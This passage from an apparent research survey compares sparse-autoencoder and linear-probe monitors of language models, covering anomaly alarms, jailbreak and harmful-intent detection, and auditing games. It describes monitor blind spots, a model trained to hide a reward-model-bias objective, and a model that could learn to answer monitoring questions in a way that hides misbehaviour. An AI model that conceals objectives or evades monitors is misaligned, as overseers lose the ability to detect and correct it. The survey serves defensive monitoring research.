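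The evidence from real data is weaker and comes from two tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with emotional intensity as the missing concept. The other was to distinguish gulls from terns in photographs. In both, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two, while ordinary cosines showed no difference. But the p-value was 0.0488 each time, barely under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the researchers had chosen sets of concepts they knew to be frustrated. Nobody has shown that the method can find a concept people hadn't thought of. It can't be expected to find one unrelated to everything on the list, because such a concept creates no contradiction.

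### Dark matter in learned dictionaries

SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and researchers call this part "dark matter". A monitor could ignore it if it were only noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looked for structure in it, using hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tests whether a linear function of the activation can predict the remainder, which is the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. If a concept has no dictionary entry and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, its contribution to the remainder is approximately that direction multiplied by the direction's dot product with the activation. This contribution is a linear function of the activation, so missing concepts should make the remainder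 linearly predictable, while random noise added by the SAE should not.

The remainder was surprisingly predictable. A linear formula explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Shrinkage of the weights does not explain this pattern, because it would make the predicted remainder point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine close to 1, and the actual cosine was about 0.5.

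As SAEs got wider, the predictable part shrank, which fits the idea that it contains concepts that larger dictionaries learn. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active atoms was fixed. If this trend continues, adding atoms to the dictionary will never be enough to eliminate it. Wider SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as narrower ones, so giving a monitor a wider dictionary may not fix its weak spots.

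Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its atoms scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are small, so the split doesn't cleanly separate missing concepts from errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single symbol for what is left over and defines it as "unmodeled structure or noise".

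Better encoding doesn't help much either. Choosing the weights with a pursuit algorithm reduced total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and hardly changed the unpredictable part. Atoms from earlier parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the remainder.

The model uses both parts of what the SAE's reconstruction leaves out. Replacing activations with the reconstruction made the model worse at predicting text, and adding back either part restored performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. A monitor that reads only the SAE's code therefore misses information that affects the model's behaviour.

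An experiment on image models suggests that some of this information is useful for detection. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) used activations to find defects in images from 40 categories. Replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them lowered the average AUROC from 0.872 to 0.837, which kept about 90% of the advantage over random guessing (0.5).

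### Different gaps for different reasons

A human-chosen dictionary lacks concepts that nobody thought to include, while a learned dictionary tends to lack concepts that were rare in its training data. Token-indexed dictionaries also have limited coverage. The Jacobian lens's sparse combinations cover at most 10% of the variance.

| Concept | Human-chosen dictionary | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
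| Foreseen and common | Covered | Usually covered |
| Foreseen but rare | Covered if someone can write examples | Often missing |
| Unforeseen but common | Missing | Usually covered, perhaps with a poor name |
| Unforeseen and rare | Missing | Usually missing |

Nerve agents are a foreseen but rare danger, so a team can write texts about them even if an SAE has no atom for them. A habit of flattering users may be unforeseen but common, appearing often in the activations long before anyone adds it to a list. The last row is the most worrying because a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to be both unforeseen and rare, and even using both dictionaries doesn't cover it.

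Training data may also lack a concept completely. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that this limits SAEs as anomaly detectors, because the training activations must include the anomaly. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a secret trigger. Collecting more ordinary text wouldn't help, since the trigger might not appear once in a billion tokens.

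After a dictionary is finished, fine-tuning can give the model a new behaviour that no entry covers. The developer could retrain the SAE on the fine-tuned model, but this works only if the new behaviour occurs in the SAE's training texts. Human-chosen directions can also become outdated. A team that kept its example texts can recalculate them with little compute, but someone still has to think of a new concept before the team can add it.

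### An alarm for unfamiliar activations

One obvious remedy is to raise an alarm whenever the dictionary fits badly, without trying to name the cause. A missing concept that stays in the remainder should make it longer, and one that scatters should activate more atoms than usual. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signs into an "energy score":

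F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here, s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which atom i is active. A remainder whose squared error is twice the median adds 2 to the score. An atom that is active on one example in 1,000 adds 6.9 for each unit of weight, while one that is active on half of them adds nothing. The score is high when the dictionary reconstructs the activation poorly or uses rarely active atoms.

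The score also has an advantage over alarms on single atoms, because its distribution was nearly the same for SAEs trained from different random starting points, even though such SAEs learn different atoms. But it works only with SAEs in which the number of active atoms can vary, which rules out plain TopK.

Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small model trained only on simple stories without typos. Putting a typo in half of the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of the words raised the average from 771.8 to 858.9. The scores for clean text and text with typos overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama had already seen plenty of typos.

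The alarm responds to unfamiliar text, most of which is harmless. The score could also distinguish the simple stories from Shakespeare and modern poetry. A warning about typos is a false alarm in a monitor meant to detect misuse, but it can be useful for catching unreliable answers, since typos in 5% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%.

The same study has more encouraging results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Successful jailbreaks activated more atoms at the last token of the prompt than failed ones. Among the 100 atoms most correlated with success, a successful jailbreak activated 10.2 on average and a failed one 5.3. But the researchers selected those atoms for this difference. They also compared jailbreaks only with other jailbreaks, so the results don't show how often the alarm would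 flag an ordinary prompt.

Tests on images give actual miss rates. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compare an image's sparse code with the average code for the category the classifier chose. Their method flags the image as unfamiliar if the similarity, averaged over several layers, falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images would trigger a false alarm. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the method missed in a vision transformer.

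| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5% |
| Textures | 20.2% |
| SSB-Hard (new categories that resemble known ones) | 83.8% |
| Average of eight datasets | 26.4% |

ViM, an older method that relies partly on the component of an activation outside the main directions of variation, missed 36.0% on average. In a second image model, ResNet-50, it did slightly better than the SAE method, missing 29.3% compared with 30.5%. Neither the code nor the remainder is clearly the better place to look. The hardest cases are new things that resemble familiar ones, as harmful requests often resemble harmless ones.

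The alarm can also miss a concept that is small compared with the usual remainder. Suppose the remainder normally holds 20% of an activation's squared length, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. A missing concept that makes up 2% of the squared length raises the remainder to only 21.6%, even if no atom picks up any of it. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the alarm catches 13% of such cases, compared with 85% when the concept makes up 10%.

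The findings on dark matter suggest an improvement that Engels and colleagues didn't test. The remainder's length is largely predictable from the activation, so an alarm could respond to the difference between the actual and predicted lengths. If the prediction removed 90% of the variance in this example, the alarm would catch about half of the 2% cases instead of 13%. This assumes that the prediction formula doesn't also predict the missing concept's contribution, which it could learn to do if the concept occurred in its fitting data.

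A good fit can also persist when the text or the model changes. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version. The reconstructions preserved the model's predictions well, both on a mixture that included chats and on Wikipedia articles. This makes it easier to reuse an SAE, but it also means a fine-tuned model can behave differently without producing a large remainder. The evidence is limited because neither kind of text was very unusual.

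Neither sign appears when a similar atom absorbs the missing concept. In the earlier example of a dictionary without "poison", the code still had two active atoms, and the remainder grew only from 1.4% to 2.5% of the squared length. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that change would go off constantly on ordinary text.

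## Detecting known harms: measured comparisons

A team that already knows which harm it is looking for can collect labelled examples and train a detector, instead of waiting for activations to look unfamiliar. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, which means earning high scores by cheating. The team still has to decide whether to train the detector on the activation x or on the code z that an SAE computes from it.

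A detector that reads SAE codes also needs labels, because someone has to find out which atoms correspond to the harm. Comparing the two detectors therefore shows which representation works better for detecting a harm that people have already named, but not whether an SAE can find a harm that nobody has named.

### Two ways to use the same labels

A probe on raw activations uses every dimension, while a probe on SAE codes usually reads only k atoms. To select them, researchers compute for each atom

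gapᵢ = |average zᵢ with the concept − average zᵢ without it|

and keep the k atoms with the largest gaps. An atom that averages 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones has a gap of 0.8, so it ranks above an atom that averages 2.0 and 1.5. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each selected atom.

In Gemma-2-9B, a raw probe has to learn 3,584 weights. If the SAE has an atom for the concept, an SAE probe needs only one, so it should need fewer labels and be less likely to fit coincidences in the training data. But an SAE probe can't use any information in the remainder, and if no atom fits the concept well, it has to combine several that fit badly.

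### 113 ordinary tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million atoms. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 atoms at the last token. The study compared them with five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

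With this many SAEs to try, one of them is bound to look good on any given test set. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a user who picks, for each dataset, the method that scores best on separate validation data. They ran this with and without SAE probes as options. When SAE probes were available, the user picked one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. An extra option can lower the average because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

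That test used up to 1,024 balanced training examples, conditions in which a raw probe already works well. So the researchers also tried as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the training labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average results in any of these conditions, although the simulated user picked them for as many as 40 datasets. Results trended slightly upward across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

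SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one of the eight such tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French ones. The best atom's label, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language, but the atom had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French because it did not activate on the French phrase.

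Irrelevant atoms explained only a small part of the loss in AUROC on the shifted data. When the researchers kept only the atom that OpenAI's o1 model ranked most relevant, AUROC on that data rose by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task, much less than the shift had lowered it. The "living room" probe used the right atom, but that atom covered only part of the concept.

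### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Harmful intent is harder to detect than a phrase, because a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request and a harmless request can quote harmful text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harmful-intent detection to test whether SAEs help a detector work on new kinds of prompts, and they expected SAEs to help.

Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The shifted test set used other datasets, two jailbreaks that the detectors hadn't seen, and new harmless tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 in the shifted set. The detectors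 took their input from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

A plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single atom couldn't fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 atoms was almost perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

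Partly because of this result, the team made SAE research a lower priority. The test could hardly have favoured SAEs, though, because the baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. It does show that a linear probe, which takes little compute, can detect harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks, and that using SAE codes instead made detection worse. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception.

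In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), Rahman reports much larger losses. The paper's benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

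The gap appeared at different layers, and wider SAEs and nonlinear classifiers didn't close it. The direction of the result agrees with the earlier work, but its size is doubtful. The score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that something also went wrong with the classifier or the match between training and test data. The small gap in the largest model doesn't show that scale solves the problem, because each model has its own SAE, and these may differ in quality.

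### How to summarise a prompt

These negative results followed an encouraging one. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers to detect prompts related to biological weapons, and the version that used SAE codes did slightly better than the one that used raw activations. They had fine-tuned the SAE partly on relevant data. To summarise a prompt, they took the maximum of each SAE atom, or of each coordinate of the raw activations, over all the prompt's tokens.

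That treatment puts the raw activations at a disadvantage, though it looks even-handed. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the harmful concept lies along (1, 1)/√2. Each token's component in that direction is only about 0.7. The coordinate-wise maximum is (2, 2), whose component is about 2.8, so a harmless prompt looks strongly harmful. Taking the maximum makes sense for an atom, which is meant to represent one concept, but not for a single coordinate, which usually doesn't represent one.

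A fairer baseline is an attention probe, which learns which tokens to rely on:

score = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), with αₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·xₛ)

Training sets both v, the direction that detects the concept, and q, the direction that indicates which tokens are relevant. Suppose three tokens have readings of −1, −1 and 5 along v, and 0, 0 and 3 along q. The third token gets 91% of the weight and the score is 4.5, while a plain average of the readings along v would be 1.

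Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters:

| SAE probe | Raw baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, by validation score | Better of last token and attention probe | 8.7% |

The SAE probes did much better when they read every token, but more than half of their apparent advantage over raw probes disappeared once the raw probes could read every token too. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from taking the maximum across tokens in their own test. They suspect that Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's message already contained the information about harm.

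The same objection applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports some of the best results for SAEs. On safety-related classification tasks, the SAE classifiers had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8 and outperformed classifiers that read the model's activations or counted words. The SAE features also transferred from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B chat model, and to toxic text in other languages without further training.

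Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the raw baselines used only one token, while the SAE classifiers combined many. Gallifant and colleagues also converted each atom's weight to yes or no. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this conversion on their own datasets, it made no significant difference, so combining tokens is the more likely source of the advantage. The transfer between languages is harder to dismiss, since it conflicts with the "living room" result. This SAE may represent toxicity in much the same way across languages.

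### Asking the model first

The information a monitor needs may be spread over many tokens, or the model may not have computed it at all. Prompted probing addresses both problems by giving the model the text again, followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" The monitor then applies a linear probe to the activation at the last token before the answer begins, and ignores the answer itself.

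In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared this with SAE probes on a version of GPT-4o. For harassment and violence, they used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for the moderation categories of OpenAI, where they work. The other two tasks were to detect the model's own wrong answers to factual questions and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their SAE had about 512,000 atoms. The probe used the maximum over the tokens for each of the 1,000 atoms with the largest gaps.

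Prompted probing did best overall when labels were scarce. With plenty of labels, the SAE probe was about as good, and it generally beat an ordinary last-token probe except on film reviews. For harassment, it needed only ten atoms to be competitive. Film reviews were different because the last token already holds most of the information about sentiment, so taking the maximum over the other tokens mainly adds noise. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better there.

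These results are more favourable to SAEs than those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but again the baselines didn't include an attention probe. Tillman and Mossing did try using the maximum and the average of raw activations, and both did worse than using the last token. The moderation tests were also small, with 149 examples of harassment and 222 of violence.

The two methods differed more clearly on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained on English passages and tested on other languages, then trained on one conversation format and tested on another. At the same accuracy on familiar data, the SAE probe did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar data in two of the four comparisons. The prompted probe did as well as the ordinary probe or better in all four.

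Combining prompts with SAEs brought little further improvement. Tillman and Mossing suggest that both methods collect the relevant information, the question by leading the model to gather it at the last token and the maximum over tokens by gathering it directly. The question might also draw out knowledge that isn't otherwise present in the activations, but the similar scores suggest that this wasn't important in these tasks.

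Prompted probing takes more compute than the other methods because the model has to process the text again. Placing the question after the text reduces this compute when there are many categories. For example, a monitor might check a 1,000-token conversation for ten harms, with a 40-token question for each. If the question comes first, the model must process the conversation ten times, for a total of 10,400 tokens. If it comes last, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result, for a total of 1,400 tokens. Placing the question last worked almost as well as naming the harm both before and after the text.

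Asking the model and reading its answer is a simpler option that needs no labels, but it takes extra processing. Tillman and Mossing found it a strong baseline, although all three kinds of probe outperformed it given enough training data, especially at detecting wrong factual answers. They also warn that a model might learn to recognise the monitoring question and answer in a way that hides its misbehaviour. A probe that reads only activations from the original conversation can't trigger this, because it adds no question.

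### Synthetic training data, real users

The strongest evidence for SAE probes under distribution shift comes from a commercial product. In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that, for privacy reasons, learned only from synthetic messages but had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

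A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message, and the detector labels every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none. The researchers compared SAE codes with raw activations, and also tried attention probes on both. The SAE probe had the highest recall on real messages and lost less than the others when moved from synthetic to real data. Rakuten put the SAE probe into use.

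DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned on the same task, matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that the probe makes it easier to add new categories, because a team doesn't have to retrain a whole model or risk its performance on the old ones.

Goodfire also reports an F1 of 96% for the SAE probe, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model to find the personal data. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably. These are good reasons to use a probe, but not an SAE probe in particular, since a probe on raw activations would save about as much.

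Goodfire had expected the raw probe to perform best and suggests several reasons it didn't. Its SAE had only eight times as many atoms as the activation has dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, so it may have split fewer concepts into fragments. The detector also had to classify individual tokens rather than whole prompts, and the shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies.

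Language may be the most important difference. On synthetic data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes did badly in other languages, but they had trained those probes only on English. Goodfire's training data contained both languages, so the probe could learn which atoms to use for each.

The type of classifier may also have mattered. The SAE probe used a random forest and the raw probe used XGBoost, both of which consist of decision trees that split the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE codes, where each number stands for one atom, better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many coordinates. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the classifier that worked best for each representation. Neither logistic regression nor the attention probes split on one number at a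 time, so the use of trees can't explain the whole result, but it does make this comparison less like the ones in which SAE probes did worse.

The SAE probe also did better in most tests with wrong labels, where Kantamneni and colleagues had found no benefit. However, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped yes-or-no labels, while Goodfire swapped the label for one kind of personal data with another, such as phone number with address, so its labels still correctly showed which tokens were sensitive.

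### Detectors without a trained classifier

An operator could skip the classifier and set an alarm on an atom labelled with the harm. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested this in 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts taken from the labels of public SAE atoms for Gemma 2. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The atom with the matching label had an average AUROC of about 0.70, far below the difference of means at about 0.94. When the researchers used labelled texts to pick the best atom for each concept, the average rose to about 0.92.

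Most of the shortfall therefore came from choosing atoms by their labels rather than from a lack of suitable atoms. The test was generous because the concepts came from the SAE's own labels. A safety team with its own list would probably find fewer good matches. The texts were also easy to classify, since a simple count of words reached about 0.91.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) also picks atoms by measured performance. It scores each atom by how well the atom separates unsafe text from safe text, then uses the best ones to monitor a reply as the model writes it. On Aegis2.0, a safety dataset, higher-scoring atoms had better precision and recall for violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning. In examples, the selected atoms responded to the harmful words themselves, while detectors trained on token-by-token labels tended to trigger too readily. The method avoids labelling every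 token, but its scores presumably still require labels for whole texts.

A model's neurons offer a dictionary that nobody has to train. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

This has the form Dz with no remainder, although the weights needn't be sparse. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons as units of meaning because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that this matters less if one looks at what a neuron contributes to the output.

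One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two unrelated contexts, mentions of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and of the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the token "John" in both. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A monitor for hacking tools that used this neuron could still raise a false alarm on the Gospel, so what a neuron adds isn't enough to determine what it detects.

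*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and Jacobian-lens readings of the vectors they add. The detectors, which used no labelled training examples, generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Like word lists for the Jacobian lens, they are therefore most useful when a team can name a harm but hasn't collected examples of it yet.

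### Does reconstruction throw away the signal?

Rahman blames the losses on how SAEs are trained. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which depends mostly on directions along which activations vary a lot, but a signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts may vary very little.

Suppose activations have a total variance of 100, and harm shows up along a single direction. Harmful prompts average 0.5 along it and harmless ones −0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. Half of the prompts are harmful. A probe along this direction has an AUROC above 0.999, but the direction accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. An SAE could drop it and still explain 99.7% of the variance, but a probe on the SAE's codes would then perform at chance.

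One way to test the explanation is to train a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b_dec instead of on x. With aᵢ for the i-th atom, its score is

w·x̂ + b = Σ (w·aᵢ) zᵢ + constant

A linear probe on the full code can reproduce any linear probe on the reconstruction by giving atom i the weight w·aᵢ. Any drop in probe performance from x to x̂ comes from signal that the SAE removed or distorted. If a probe on selected atoms does even worse, the additional drop comes from how the atoms were selected or how the probe was trained.

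Smith and colleagues ran this test for harmful intent. The table shows how much AUROC fell when the probe read reconstructions.

| SAE | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Reconstruction removes useful signal, but the loss is noticeable only on unfamiliar prompts. A drop of 0.048 from a baseline of 0.999 is serious because the probe then ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 incorrectly, compared with one in 1,000. Perhaps familiar prompts contain several clues to harm and the SAE preserves enough of them, but it loses the clues that still work on new jailbreaks. Or the SAE may reconstruct unfamiliar prompts less accurately. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

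Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of the overall gap between SAE and linear probes, but it reduced the reconstruction loss by only about a fifth. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from atoms that matched harmful intent better, rather than from recovering signal that the original SAE had discarded.

Tillman and Mossing's results suggest that the activation rule is one place where signal is lost. On film reviews, a probe that read the encoder's scores at the last token, before the rule set most of them to zero, was competitive with a probe on raw activations. When they took the maximum over tokens, reading the scores before or after the rule made no difference, perhaps because a concept that falls below the cutoff at one token can pass it at another.

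Rahman's own evidence is less direct. In the part of activation space that carries the safety signal, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% in what the reconstruction left out. This is consistent with SAEs discarding safety-relevant directions, but the probes also seem to have had other problems. When Rahman gave a probe both the raw activations and the SAE codes, it recovered between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance. This probe had all the information in the raw activations, so lost signal can't explain the results below 100%. A more likely cause is overfitting to the thousands of extra inputs, which could also have lowered the scores of probes given only SAE codes.

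Smith and colleagues suggest other reasons why an SAE probe might fail. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help much. Its boundaries also depend on the labeller's judgement, though that would make it odd that a linear probe transfers so well. Or the SAE may have atoms for misleading clues that are just as good as its atoms for real ones, so limiting the probe to a few atoms doesn't help it pick the right ones.

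Discarding signal can even help when that signal is misleading. Synthetic messages probably have quirks that real ones lack, and a probe on raw activations can learn to rely on them. If the SAE had no atoms for those quirks, its codes would leave them out. This would explain why Goodfire's SAE probe handled real messages better. Comparing probes on activations with probes on reconstructions could confirm it, but Goodfire doesn't report that comparison.

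## Finding behaviour nobody listed

Linear probes usually beat learned dictionaries at detecting known harms, but a probe can only detect something that someone has already named. A safety team also has to find problems that aren't on its list, and this may become harder from a model's text alone. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on misbehaviour that models don't put into words.

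### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

*Position*, the paper that treats discovery as the main purpose of SAEs, explains their mixed record by whether a task takes a concept as input or produces concepts as output. SAEs have mostly lost to simpler methods when the concept is an input, as when someone wants to detect it, steer a model towards it or make a model forget it. Their main successes are tasks where concepts are the output, such as finding which ones predict an outcome.

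In one of those successes, Movva and colleagues looked for what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked the atoms that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another success, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Someone working from a list of concepts would probably not have trained a probe for "rabbit", but an atom for it was active before the model began the second line, so the model had apparently planned its rhyme.

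An unreliable atom can still be useful for the same reason. Suppose an atom for surprise is active on only 60% of surprising headlines. A monitor that relies on it misses the other 40%. But a researcher who has read the atom's label can have every headline marked directly for surprise and test the hypothesis on those marks, without using the atom again.

"Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have specified the concept in advance. The concept itself can be familiar, as surprise is. Both successes also started from something the researchers had already chosen to explain, either engagement or a rhyme, which let them select a few atoms out of thousands. A team facing a completely unexpected kind of misbehaviour may have nothing to sort the atoms by. SAEs are therefore better suited to finding an unlisted cause of a known outcome than to finding an unlisted outcome.

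Samuel Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objects that the distinction leaves out an important case, in which people can name a concept but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might be reporting its own beliefs or repeating people's beliefs back to them, and the two look identical whenever the people are right. Marks guesses that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from unanticipated problems and most of it from cases like this. Another participant in the same online discussion doubts that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

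### Surprises in training data

Datasets used for safety training often include an outcome for each example, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Developers use these preference data to train models to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Movva and colleagues used an SAE to find which features of the answers predicted the choice. According to *Position*, they found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers emphasising environmental sustainability. A developer who trained on these data without checking them could teach a model both preferences.

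This kind of discovery may not need an SAE. Marks points out that Kantamneni and colleagues also found spurious correlations using ordinary linear probes. A reader can look for a shortcut by examining the texts that a probe scores highest, so the advantage of SAEs may be mainly that their atoms are already separated.

Marks and colleagues had earlier used SAE atoms to repair a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. A person judged which atoms were about gender, and the researchers switched those off. Marks isn't sure the SAE helped discover the problem, and considers the repair more impressive because it needed no labelled examples of gender. But the task was easier than it had seemed, because deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too.

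### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game to test discovery on a misaligned model. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others weren't, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide why. (This is the model in which the Jacobian lens later found "reward" and "bias".)

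Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to bring out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and had no access to its training data. SAEs therefore contributed to a real discovery, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in the game.

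A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues gives more reason to think that success depended largely on the data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI agents could succeed at the same task with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on data without them. The successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. If a model had learned a bad objective from hints scattered over many documents, there might be no such document to find, and perhaps no atom for the objective either.

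### Descriptions in place of atoms

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a method that has no list of atoms. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation x and writes a description of less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

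‖x − reconstructor(verbalizer(x))‖²

The text replaces the sparse code, and the remainder is whatever the reconstructor can't rebuild. This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so to encourage this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises that to 60–80%.

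The two models could in principle develop a private code, such as using word order to encode numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the plain meaning of the descriptions.

The method has already led researchers to something nobody had listed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This suggested that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such data and found it.

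They also repeated the hidden-objective task, giving the investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools. This time, they trained the NLA and the SAE on general text without the invented documents. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew its habits were documented biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the SAE |
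|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data, including the invented documents | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More successes | No reliable improvement |

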